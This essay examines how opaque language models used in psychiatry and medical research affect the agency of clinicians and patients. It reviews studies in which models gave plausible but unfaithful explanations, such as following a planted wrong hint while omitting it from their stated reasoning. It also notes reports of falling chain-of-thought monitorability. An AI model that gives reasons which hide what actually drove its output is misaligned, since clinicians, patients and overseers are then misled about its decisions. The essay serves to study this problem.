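# Opaque language models and the agency of researchers, clinicians and patients

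## Language models in research and care, and the ways they are opaque

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to classify text or produce more of it. Clinics and research groups use language models, including large language models (LLMs), for work that people used to do by reading, such as going through case notes or sorting interview transcripts. These models are called opaque because the people who rely on the results usually cannot find out how or why a model produced a particular output.

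Several philosophers hold that people subject to an opaque model's output lose something, even when the output is correct. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, start from the claim that opaque models impede our agency when they automate consequential decisions. Their examples are a loan and a job application. Whether the claim holds for language models in medicine depends on what "opaque" and "agency" mean, and on how opacity is supposed to impede agency.

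### Four uses and one patient

Some models score clinical notes: a patient's notes go in and a number or a label comes out. *Enhancing diabetes risk stratification through natural language processing* describes one that estimates the risk of diabetes partly from free text, where phrases about sedentary habits, diet and stress went with high scores. Among the 102 studies in a 2023 review, *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, four assessed suicide risk. One of the four models was accurate enough for use in a clinic, with an AUC of 0.83. (Given one patient at risk and one not, such a model gives the higher score to the right patient about 83 times in 100.)

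Models also advise clinicians. The same review covers a system designed to guide therapists by predicting their most likely next move in a counselling session, and another that suggested more empathic wording for written messages. Other models answer patients directly, often with no clinician in the conversation. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, a 2024 review, recommends that developers make clear when information comes from an LLM.

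The remaining use is coding text for research, which means sorting passages into categories so that researchers can count them. In one project from the 2023 review, human raters labelled some therapy sessions, and a model trained on those labels labelled the rest. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.22 to 0.94 depending on the category. The researchers then related the model's labels to symptom improvement in 17,572 patients, so the finding depends on how accurate those labels were.

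In an invented case, a forty-one-year-old woman sees a psychiatrist every month at an outpatient clinic for recurrent depression. Each night the clinic runs a language model over the day's notes. After her latest visit, the model labels her at high risk of suicide, although the psychiatrist had written that she "denies suicidal ideation", the usual wording for a patient who says she has no thoughts of ending her life. The model also generates a short paragraph of reasons for the label. The label leads to a phone call, weekly visits and a flag that other departments can see. The psychiatrist did not expect the label, and the patient wants to know what in her notes caused it. A research group that uses the same model to code the clinic's records has also counted her among its high-risk cases.

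*Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, a case study from January 2026, describes a project in which the data scientists prioritized predictive performance and chose a complex model, while the clinicians wanted one they could understand. The clinicians' feedback made explainability a key objective. When a patient's risk score was raised, they needed to know which factors had contributed most and which of those they could change.

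### How a note becomes a label

A small program first splits the note into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a long row of numbers. The rows then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model multiplies the rows by its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and mixes information from other tokens into each token's row. It recalculates how much to take from each token for every text. Engineers call this mixing step attention. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are models built around attention.

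At the top of the stack comes a score *z* for every token on the list, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the whole computation again. To classify a note, the program can use the same kind of computation but produce only two scores, one for "high risk" and one for "not high risk".

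Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The training software feeds in a batch of text, checks what probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually add further rounds of training with example answers and human ratings. No one has to write a rule about suicide or about how "denies" changes the meaning of the words after it. Whatever the model has learned about these matters is spread over its parameters, which may number many billions.

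Older programs for clinical text were easier to follow. A word-count model has one weight per word. It adds up the weights of the words in the note, adds a constant, and converts the total *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). In an invented example that leaves out the rest of the note, the constant is −3.0 and the weights are −0.4 for "denies", +1.2 for "suicidal" and +0.9 for "ideation". The phrase "denies suicidal ideation" raises the total from −3.0 to −1.3, and the estimated risk from about 5% to about 21%. So recording that the outpatient *denies* suicidal thoughts more than quadruples her estimated risk.

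This looks like a mistake, though it could be right on average, since clinicians may tend to write the phrase down when they had a reason to ask. Either way, the psychiatrist can see what the program did with the phrase and argue about it. A statistician could suggest a fix, such as a separate weight for the pair "denies suicidal".

A transformer has no single weight for "denies" that anyone could look up. The row of numbers for "suicidal" changes from layer to layer as information flows into it from "denies" and everything else in the note. "Denies" may lower the score in one note and raise it in another, where the next sentence says that the patient's sister is worried. The psychiatrist could delete the word and run the model again to see how the score changes, but the result holds only for that note and doesn't show how the remaining words produce the score. Nothing in the computation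 need be hidden, since an engineer with the parameters could print out every multiplication, but the printout would be far too long for anyone to work out from it why the model gave that score.

Researchers have accepted opaque models because context improves accuracy. In one comparison from *Natural language processing for mental health interventions*, an attention-based model rated the emotional tone of therapy transcripts with an agreement score of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two word-list methods scored 0.25 and 0.31, and human raters scored 0.42. Forty of the 102 studies in the review used features from deep neural networks, the family that includes transformers. Only five deep-learning studies used any method to interpret the model.

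### Access, training and inference opacity

The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Both definitions are relative to a person, so the same program can be opaque to an outpatient and clear to an engineer. They are also strict, since a single unknown step is enough. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) instead defines opacity as a matter of degree. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. This definition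 fits clinical practice better, because people there often know part of the explanation.

Vaassen also lists sources of opacity, referring to earlier work by the sociologist Jenna Burrell. An institution may withhold information about its system, the audience may lack the training to follow an explanation, or even experts may not understand the machine learning itself.

When an owner keeps a model, its data or its reasoning text secret, the result can be called access opacity. People's lack of training matters a great deal in practice, but it does not need its own category here, because someone who understands an explanation can pass it on. If a statistician can say why the outpatient got her label, the statistician can tell the psychiatrist, who can tell the outpatient, provided they find the time.

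When experts cannot explain a model's output either, nobody has a reason to pass on. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguished two kinds of opacity in neural networks in general, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) applies the distinction to medicine. Training opacity means that even experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters, because learning is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including their order. Inference opacity means that even experts with full access to the model cannot say why a particular input gave a particular output, because a model with millions of parameters exceeds what a person can hold in short-term memory.

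Inference opacity and training opacity can each occur without the other. A model with two parameters is easy to understand, but if software adjusted them over a million examples in random order, nobody may be able to say which examples mattered. In a word-count model with a million weights, a statistician may be able to retrace how each weight follows from the data, but a long note can still involve too many weights to take in. In the clinic, inference opacity hides why the outpatient's notes produced the label, while training opacity hides why the model associates certain phrases with suicide and which past patients' records led to that association.

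The remedies also differ. Disclosure removes access opacity only for those who receive it. If a regulator makes the vendor open its files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, the outpatient learns only what the auditor may tell her. Removing training opacity would require a complete record of the data, their order and the random starting values. It would also require a way to condense that record, since a log of every update to every parameter is no more readable than the model. Developers can also avoid training opacity by choosing a method whose result does not depend on the order of the data.

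Removing inference opacity would require a description of the computation that is short enough for a person to hold in mind and detailed enough to be true of a particular patient's score. These requirements conflict because shortening the description leaves out detail, and the missing detail may be what determined the score.

### Three test cases

Suppose the clinic's model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the parameters for anyone to download. This removes access opacity for the parameters, though it may remain for the training data, which the developer can withhold. The clinic's engineers can now run the model on their own machines, experiment with it freely and record every number inside it. Inference opacity remains, because they still cannot tell the outpatient why she got the label.

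Suppose next that the label comes from a regression on ten variables, such as age, past attempts and recent admissions, and that the vendor keeps the formula secret. The outpatient still has a label and no reason for it. But an analyst at the vendor could explain her score in a minute, so the opacity is entirely access opacity, and a regulator could end it by ordering the vendor to disclose the formula. The formula is also hard to keep secret. If the log-odds of high risk equal b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀, a person who can enter invented patients and see the exact probabilities can recover all eleven coefficients from eleven well-chosen queries. No comparable method exists for a transformer, because even a full list of its parameters would not supply the explanation.

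In the last case, which involves no model, the psychiatrist has a bad feeling about the outpatient and cannot say where it comes from, though nobody is withholding anything. The feeling grew out of years of seeing patients whom the psychiatrist has mostly forgotten, and no neurologist could trace how this patient set it off. If the definitions above extend to people, an intuition has both training opacity and inference opacity. *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a 2020 paper, argues that medicine has dealt with black boxes for millennia, including the human brain. Vaassen reports related objections from other philosophers, who argue that courts rely on judges without knowing how their brains work and that doctors use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

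The definitions lead to the right conclusion here, and I think most clinicians would agree, though that is a guess with no survey behind it. The conclusion is awkward for anyone who blames opacity alone, because doctors' hunches are opaque too, and they would have taken away patients' agency long before computers if opacity were enough to do so.

*AI in Cardiac Imaging* points to conversation as a difference between doctors and programs, because a patient can question a doctor about the parts of the decision that matter to her. That distinction held fairly well in 2020, but a chat model will now answer follow-up questions for as long as anyone asks them. It remains unclear whether its answers have anything to do with how the label was produced.

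### What agency means here

Agency is a person's ability to understand an output, contest it and act on it for their own reasons. This definition follows the three purposes that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets for explanations of automated decisions: to help people understand a decision, contest it and alter future ones.

Acting involves more than changing future decisions. A rejected loan applicant wants a different result next time, and advice on how to get it helps with that. The outpatient could lower her score by no longer mentioning certain things to her psychiatrist, but this would change only the label, not the danger she is in. She needs to decide whether weekly visits make sense for her. The psychiatrist has to decide whether to change the treatment, and the researcher has to decide whether to keep her in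 the high-risk group.

Trust is an attitude, and a person can have it without being able to act. Vaassen imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that screens all applicants for government jobs more reliably than any rival. Applicants might trust it completely on the word of an authority, but they still cannot prepare for it if they do not know what counts in their favour. Likewise, the outpatient may trust her clinic and accept every label it gives her without knowing what the labels are based on.

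Autonomy is broader than agency. It includes whether a person's wishes are her own and whether she has decent options, and severe depression or a lack of money can damage it even when no model is involved. Agency, as used here, concerns a particular output. The outpatient may have little agency over her risk label and still run the rest of her life as she likes.

Part of the link between opacity and agency is close to true by definition, because someone who cannot find out why an output arose fails to understand it in at least one respect. Vaassen goes further and treats opacity and ignorance of how to influence an outcome as inseparable by definition. The link to the wider notion of agency needs more argument, because the outpatient might fully understand what "high risk" means, and have good grounds to dispute the rating, without knowing how the model produced it.

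### The argument in four premises

The case that opacity reduces agency runs as follows:

1. Users, including patients, cannot inspect how an output arose.
2. The explanations they are offered are not reliable accounts of how it arose.
3. Without reliable reasons they cannot judge the output, consent to what follows from it or challenge it.
4. Nothing else does the work of reasons.

Therefore, opacity reduces their agency.

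The easiest premise to grant is that users cannot inspect the process. For a transformer, this follows from inference opacity, and it would stop being true only if researchers found a way to read the model's internal activity in terms that people can use. It is also true of the secret regression for now, but that could change as soon as the regression is disclosed.

The premise about explanations needs to be tested by experiment. The outpatient's label came with a paragraph of reasons, which may well be convincing without being faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the output. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning, arguing that these can still help clinicians predict its behaviour and tell its correct outputs from its mistakes. If so, an explanation can be useful without being fully accurate about the model, and the word "reliable" in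 the premise has to be read carefully.

Several scholars argue that people lose abilities when they don't know a model's reasons. Hatherley and colleagues set out three problems, which they take from the philosopher Maya Krishnan. A clinician who cannot follow a model's reasoning is not justified in accepting its recommendation, cannot detect bias or spurious reasoning behind it, and has no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. The psychiatrist, who saw no warning signs, is a clear example of the third problem, because the psychiatrist cannot compare the grounds for the two verdicts. This also affects patients. Sarker, Al-Garadi and colleagues (2021), in *Defining Patient-Oriented Natural Language Processing*, observe that medical experts who cannot interpret a system's decisions cannot explain the reasons to patients when the two are meant to decide together.

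Even so, the step does not always hold. If the notes confuse the outpatient with another patient, she can challenge the label by pointing to the error, without understanding how transformers work.

Most of the dispute is about the claim that nothing can substitute for reasons. People sensibly act on much that they cannot explain, usually because it has a good record or because someone takes responsibility for it. Hatherley and colleagues note that information about a system's reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding its outputs in some situations. A second psychiatrist could also examine the outpatient afresh and ignore the label. It is harder to say whether these substitutes restore all of the patient's agency or only her doctor's confidence.

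The word "reduces" also needs a comparison. The unexplained label looks like a loss compared with a colleague who gives reasons and stands by them. It may be no worse than the psychiatrist's bad feeling, and in a clinic where nobody had noticed anything, it at least prompts the psychiatrist to ask the patient how she is.

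## Stated reasons: plausible explanations and faithful ones

The explanation that came with the outpatient's label cites poor sleep, a recent move away from her family and an overdose nine years ago. Her psychiatrist would find it convincing, since these are all recognised risk factors. But suppose a nurse recorded her last visit on a template that the clinic mostly keeps for patients in crisis, and training had led the model to score anything on that template highly. The explanation would be clinically sound but unrelated to why the model gave her the label. The psychiatrist would ask about her sleep, she might insist that the overdose was long ago, and neither would find out that the template had caused the label.

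Someone would have to experiment on the model to discover this, because reading the paragraph more carefully would not reveal it. Researchers have run such experiments since 2023, several of them with medical questions.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The usual definition of faithfulness comes from a 2020 paper by the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) summarises it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the process behind an output. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree because they thought a pass-or-fail standard was unrealistic.

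An explanation can be plausible to the outpatient and not to her psychiatrist, because plausibility depends on the reader. Faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model. The psychiatrist's training therefore helps less than it seems to, since she can use it to judge whether the explanation is medically sound but not whether it describes how the model worked.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four requirements. The steps must be relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would make a difference. The conclusion must depend on the steps, not on some other factor that they conceal. The explanation must be complete, which means including every factor that mattered critically, though not every computation. They apply the last requirement, sound reasoning, more loosely, because an explanation can accurately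 report bad reasoning. The outpatient's paragraph is incomplete because it leaves out the template. If the model ignored her sleep altogether, the paragraph also fails the relevance requirement.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, not the patient. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about research, where a test of faithfulness compares the explanation only with the model and not with how the phenomenon itself works. The group that codes the clinic's records could learn exactly how the model scores a note and still know nothing new about why people attempt suicide.

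### How the explanations are made

Word attribution gives each word in the note a number for its share in the score. A program called LIME makes many copies of the note with different words missing, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Another program, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It treats the words as joining the note one at a time and averages, over every possible order, how far the score moves when a given word joins:

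share of word i = average over all orders of [score(earlier words plus i) − score(earlier words)]

In an invented example, the model gives a note a 5% risk when both "denies" and "suicidal" are missing, 5% with "denies" alone, 40% with "suicidal" alone and 10% with both. Adding "denies" first changes the score by 0 points and adding it second changes it by −30, so its share is the average, −15. "Suicidal" adds 35 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is +20. The shares correctly add up to the 5-point difference between having neither word and having both. But a psychiatrist who sees +20 and −15 on a chart cannot tell that "denies" lowers the score only when "suicidal" is also present. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, describe this as a general limit of both programs, which show the features that most influenced a prediction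 but not the associations the model has learned.

Attention weights were an easier alternative, popular in the late 2010s. Engineers would colour each word according to how much the model drew on it. The weights come from the model's actual computation, but each set covers only one of many layers, and few researchers now accept an attention heat map alone as an explanation.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "without the sentence about the overdose, the label would have been 'not high risk'". Anyone who can run the model can check such a statement. It can still mislead, because dozens of other edits might also flip the label, and whoever chooses which one to report shapes the explanation. Some edits also describe patients who could not exist. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied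 an earlier method to breast cancer records and got medically inconsistent cases. They also point out that most methods change one thing at a time and so miss factors that matter only in combination.

With a chain of thought, the model generates its own explanation as step-by-step text before or with its answer. Each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so text can influence an answer that follows it but not one that precedes it. Even text that comes first may have no influence, because the model processes the whole question before it generates any reasoning and may already have computed an answer by then. Nothing in the training described earlier forces the text to match the computation.

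### Taking the evidence away

If an explanation is faithful, the evidence it cites should affect the model's answer. In March 2026 Afolabi and colleagues tested this on the commercial models ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They drew 100 multiple-choice questions at random from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to answer in at most five steps, each with a reason and an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time and asked the question again. They describe this as removing reasoning steps, although they removed the evidence that the steps quoted from the question.

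Their main measure is causal density:

causal density = (1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t 1[ŷ_i^(−t) ≠ ŷ_i]

Here N is the number of questions and T_i is the number of steps for question i. The model's original answer is ŷ_i, and ŷ_i^(−t) is its answer after the passage quoted in step t is removed. The bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. If a question has four steps and removing the quoted passage changes the answer for only one of them, that question contributes 0.25.

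Causal density was 0.10 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.11 for Gemini, so about nine times in ten a model gave the same answer without the evidence it had cited.

An example from Afolabi and colleagues makes this result look less damning. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, and the answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. One reasoning step quotes the phrase about recurrent infections. The researchers blank out that phrase, but the next sentence still mentions his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, and the silver hair and vacuoles remain. A paediatrician would give the same answer without the phrase, and nobody would conclude that she had invented her reasons.

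The problem arises in other examples too. Suppose a word-count model like the one in the previous section has a constant of −3 and three findings that add 2 each, and answers "yes" whenever the total is above 0. With all three findings, the total is 3. Removing any one finding lowers it to 1, so the answer is still "yes". An explanation that listed the constant and the three weights would be complete and exactly true, yet its causal density would be zero. Jiang and colleagues likewise object that blanking out one step at a time cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound on the influence of the steps.

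They also report that removing the cited evidence corrected a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones, which they read as a sign that the models were making up reasons afterwards. But there were far more right answers to spoil. ChatGPT first got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Removals spoiled 5% of the right answers, or between four and five, and corrected 31% of the wrong ones, or between two and three. The same calculation gives a net loss for Claude and Gemini, and accuracy fell for all three models, so on balance the cited evidence was helping.

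Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test in September 2026 with six models and 150 questions from the same collection. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted these concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, and the share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox. They suggest that models reach right answers by shortcuts, meaning cues that predict the answer without reflecting the patient's condition, and then give plausible reasons.

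Redundant evidence explains the pattern at least as well. An easy exam question usually offers several clues that point to the same answer, so a right answer survives the loss of one. A wrong answer is often only slightly favored over the alternatives, so almost any deletion can change it. The results on difficulty fit this explanation. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, and a good diagnostician would probably also score low on easy cases. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion can leave redundant cues in place, and they treat the results on difficulty as exploratory because only 23 questions counted as hard.

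They also put each question to each model ten times. The models usually repeated their answers, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 3% to 14% between runs. Differences in wording may explain some of this variation. Still, if the clinic ran the outpatient's notes again, she might well get the same label with a different set of reasons, and she would have no way to know which set to dispute.

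### Changing what the question says

A researcher can also alter evidence instead of deleting it, and see whether the reasoning and the answer change. In August 2026, Xu, Gao and colleagues did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* with 14 models and four sets of medical exam questions. Their software changed a patient's age or sex, turned "reports" into "does not report", or swapped "mild" for "severe".

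One of the questions asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that climbers get when they ascend too fast. The options are acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, reasoned about acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. The researchers then replaced "acute" with "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, in which people who have lived at altitude for years produce too many red blood cells. In its new reasoning, the model equated mountain sickness with the acute kind, discussed the treatment for that, and chose acetazolamide again.

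The answer is still defensible, since doctors have used acetazolamide for the chronic illness too. The fault lies in the reasoning, which justifies an answer to the original question. Xu and colleagues count a case as decoupled when the reasoning does not register the edit and the answer does not change. Over 10,615 edited questions, the results were:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
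|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not register the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9% figure covers only the 11 models with public parameters, because the researchers had not stored the reasoning text of the three closed models. Individual figures ranged widely, from 26% to 96%. The software counted an edit as registered if the new word appeared in the reasoning, a crude rule that often counted edits the reasoning had not registered. Using another language model to classify the reasoning by meaning instead gave a figure of 74.3%.

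Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edits and agreed that 98.5% left the original answer defensible. A model that kept its answer was therefore usually right to do so, and can be criticized only for what its reasoning left out. That criticism is sometimes fair, as with the mountain sickness. But if an edit changes a patient's age from 50 to 75 and the age has no bearing on the drug, a competent doctor might not mention it either. Xu and colleagues concede that a model could process the new fact, determine that it made no difference and leave it out of its stated reasoning.

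In the mountain sickness case, if the model processed the edited question as though it still read "acute", then its reasoning about the acute illness is an accurate report of a mistake. A doctor who read it would see that the model had the wrong disease. Reasoning can therefore help a reader even if it is "decorative", which Xu and colleagues define as having no causal role in the answer. This may be why they use that term for such reasoning and say that it is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness.

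The more worrying cases are the 16.6% in which the answer changed and nothing in the reasoning indicated why. The clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 harmful. In one, the model reclassified a patient who seemed to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from urgent to non-urgent after the patient's demographic details were changed.

Xu and colleagues supported the main result with two other tests. They shortened the reasoning, deleted steps or altered numbers in it, then let the model continue from there. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. They also asked nine models to answer with no reasoning at all, and the typical model did about as well. These tests are good evidence that the models' answers to these questions did not depend on the written reasoning. But the questions are multiple-choice, and a model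 can answer many of them from memory. Barez and colleagues discuss other researchers' view that on harder tasks the written steps are part of the computation, and the model cannot reach the answer without them. Xu and colleagues did not test whether interpreting a year of contradictory clinic notes is such a task.

The 11 models are also small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) are well behind the best models of late 2026. The result is therefore limited evidence about the best models. This limitation matters less for a hospital that runs a small model on its own machines to keep patients' records on site.

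### Planting a hint

The best-known tests add something to the question that should not affect the answer. In 2023, as Barez and colleagues recount, Miles Turpin and others gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Both models are now obsolete. When Afolabi and colleagues ran the same test on the three commercial models they studied, with the right answer always at B in the examples, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

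An open suggestion worked much better. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the line was true, accuracy rose to 99% or 100%. When it was false, this happened:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
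| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint equally often whether or not its reasoning mentioned the hint. When the hint was right, Claude's reasoning never mentioned the hint.

The redundancy objection does not apply here, because the models gave the right answer without the hint and the wrong one with it. The hint clearly drove the change, so an explanation that omits it omits the main reason for the answer. The result is less shocking than it looks, because developers train these models to take what a user tells them seriously, and the prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. The researchers also searched for mentions of the hint by matching phrases such as "based on the hint", which could miss subtler acknowledgements. Even so, something similar could easily happen in a clinic. A referral letter in the outpatient's file might describe her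 as "clearly high risk", and the model might repeat that verdict but explain it by citing her sleep rather than the letter.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, do somewhat better. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, which Barez and colleagues summarise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

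### Omission or unfaithfulness

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is not a sufficient explanation unless someone verifies it by other means. They do not want people to stop using it, and they grant that it helps with communication and monitoring, but they object to misplaced trust in it. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

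Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to inferring that an explanation is unfaithful because it omits the hint. A transformer performs so many computations in parallel that a few sentences can describe only some of them. They argue that an explanation without the hint may therefore be incomplete but accurate.

The simpler of their two main pieces of evidence comes from repeated sampling. They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, sampled up to 128 explanations for each question, and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in a batch would mention the professor. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the chance was close to 0.9 with batches of 16. They infer that the model can report the hint but often doesn't.

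That figure can be high even when a model rarely discloses the hint. If a model mentioned the hint in one explanation out of eight, on every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries would be 1 − (7/8)^16, or about 0.88. Zaman and Srivastava reply that more tries hardly helped when the hint was a piece of metadata or a pattern of black squares, so the method does separate hints that these models can report from hints that they almost never report. But the outpatient gets only one explanation, so it doesn't help her that another might have mentioned the template.

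Their other evidence is stronger. They wanted to know whether reasoning that never mentions the hint still carries its influence, so they split the influence into two parts. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model generates for each, and let p be the probability it gives to the hinted answer:

direct effect = average of [p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

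indirect effect = average of [p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers take reasoning that the model generated with the hint, place it after the same question with the hint removed, and check whether the hinted answer becomes more likely. Reasoning generated with the professor's hint made that answer more likely for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning was therefore helping to produce the answer and was not just made up afterwards.

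The explanation does causally affect the model's answer, as Zaman and Srivastava say. But the hint has steered its argument towards a planted conclusion, and the argument reads as though it came from the facts of the case. A psychiatrist who studied it would learn something true about how the model got from the reasoning to the answer, but nothing about why the reasoning took that direction.

Much of the disagreement is over what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be complete, so one that leaves out a decisive factor is unfaithful by definition. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness and faithfulness as separate properties. Their distinction helps an engineer who wants to know whether longer reasoning would help, but it matters less to a patient, because the omitted factor may be the only one worth challenging. For the patient's purposes, Barez and colleagues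 have the better case. They briefly acknowledge that hint tests may overstate the problem, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is a risk.

Zaman and Srivastava also report a weakness in their method. The language model they used to detect mentions of a hint had 36% precision and 31% recall, so most of the mentions it flagged were false and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held. Most of the models they studied were small, but they found similar effects in several tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

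### What readers can do with the reasons

Plausibility has to be tested with people. Afolabi and colleagues had the three commercial models answer the same 30 questions, which members of the public had posted to a medical forum. They then asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them.

The physicians saw clear differences in medical accuracy, rating ChatGPT 4.03, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49, and in completeness, where ChatGPT scored 4.19 and Gemini 2.98. They also rated ChatGPT's answers as the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople liked all three models' answers and found ChatGPT's the easiest to act on. But their ranking for ease of understanding was the reverse of the physicians' ranking for accuracy, with Gemini highest (4.20) and ChatGPT lowest (3.83). The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate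 and complete also tended to be harder for lay readers to understand.

The groups were small, the laypeople were about 25 years old on average, and agreement within each group was only moderate. The ratings also don't measure faithfulness, because no physician could see how a model had arrived at its advice, though the paper sometimes describes the physicians' scores in those terms. They do suggest that a patient's sense of having understood an answer is a poor guide to its quality. Separate experiments examine how explanations affect doctors' own decisions.

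Mayne and colleagues propose a test that is closer to what readers want from a reason. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, then someone who has read it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on short descriptions of people, including patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or a recurrence of breast cancer. A model would give a yes-or-no answer and explain it. Five other language models then had to predict its answer for a second real person who differed from the first in at most two respects, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

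gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. The researchers also swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer, to test whether textbook reasons would help just as much, since a competent model mostly follows the textbook. A model's own explanations worked better, even when the other model was more capable, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that the other explanations lack. This supports the view of Hatherley and colleagues that an explanation can be approximate and still help people predict a system's behaviour, although the readers in this experiment were programs.

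The same study found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The rate was around 7% for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

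The premise that explanations are not reliable accounts therefore holds, but in a weaker form than its defenders sometimes claim. Stated reasons carry information about how a model behaves across thousands of cases, but the outpatient has only her own case and cannot tell whether her paragraph is misleading. Someone at the clinic could find out more by moving her note to an ordinary template, running the model again and seeing whether the label changes, but they would first have to suspect the template, and the paragraph gives them no reason to.

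Newer models may not close the gap. GPT-5.2 is already some way behind the frontier. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) note that OpenAI reported a substantial fall in how well people can monitor the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

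## Reasons read from inside the model

If a hospital's engineers could translate the numbers inside a model into terms such as "past overdose" or "crisis template", they would not have to rely on the reasons the model writes. They might find that the template caused the outpatient's label, even if nobody had suspected it. Much recent work on this problem uses a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

### From a row of numbers to named features

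A token's row at any layer of a transformer often holds a thousand numbers or more. An engineer learns little by reading them one at a time, because a single number rises and falls with many unrelated things. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than the row has numbers. Each concept corresponds to a pattern across the whole row, and the patterns overlap.

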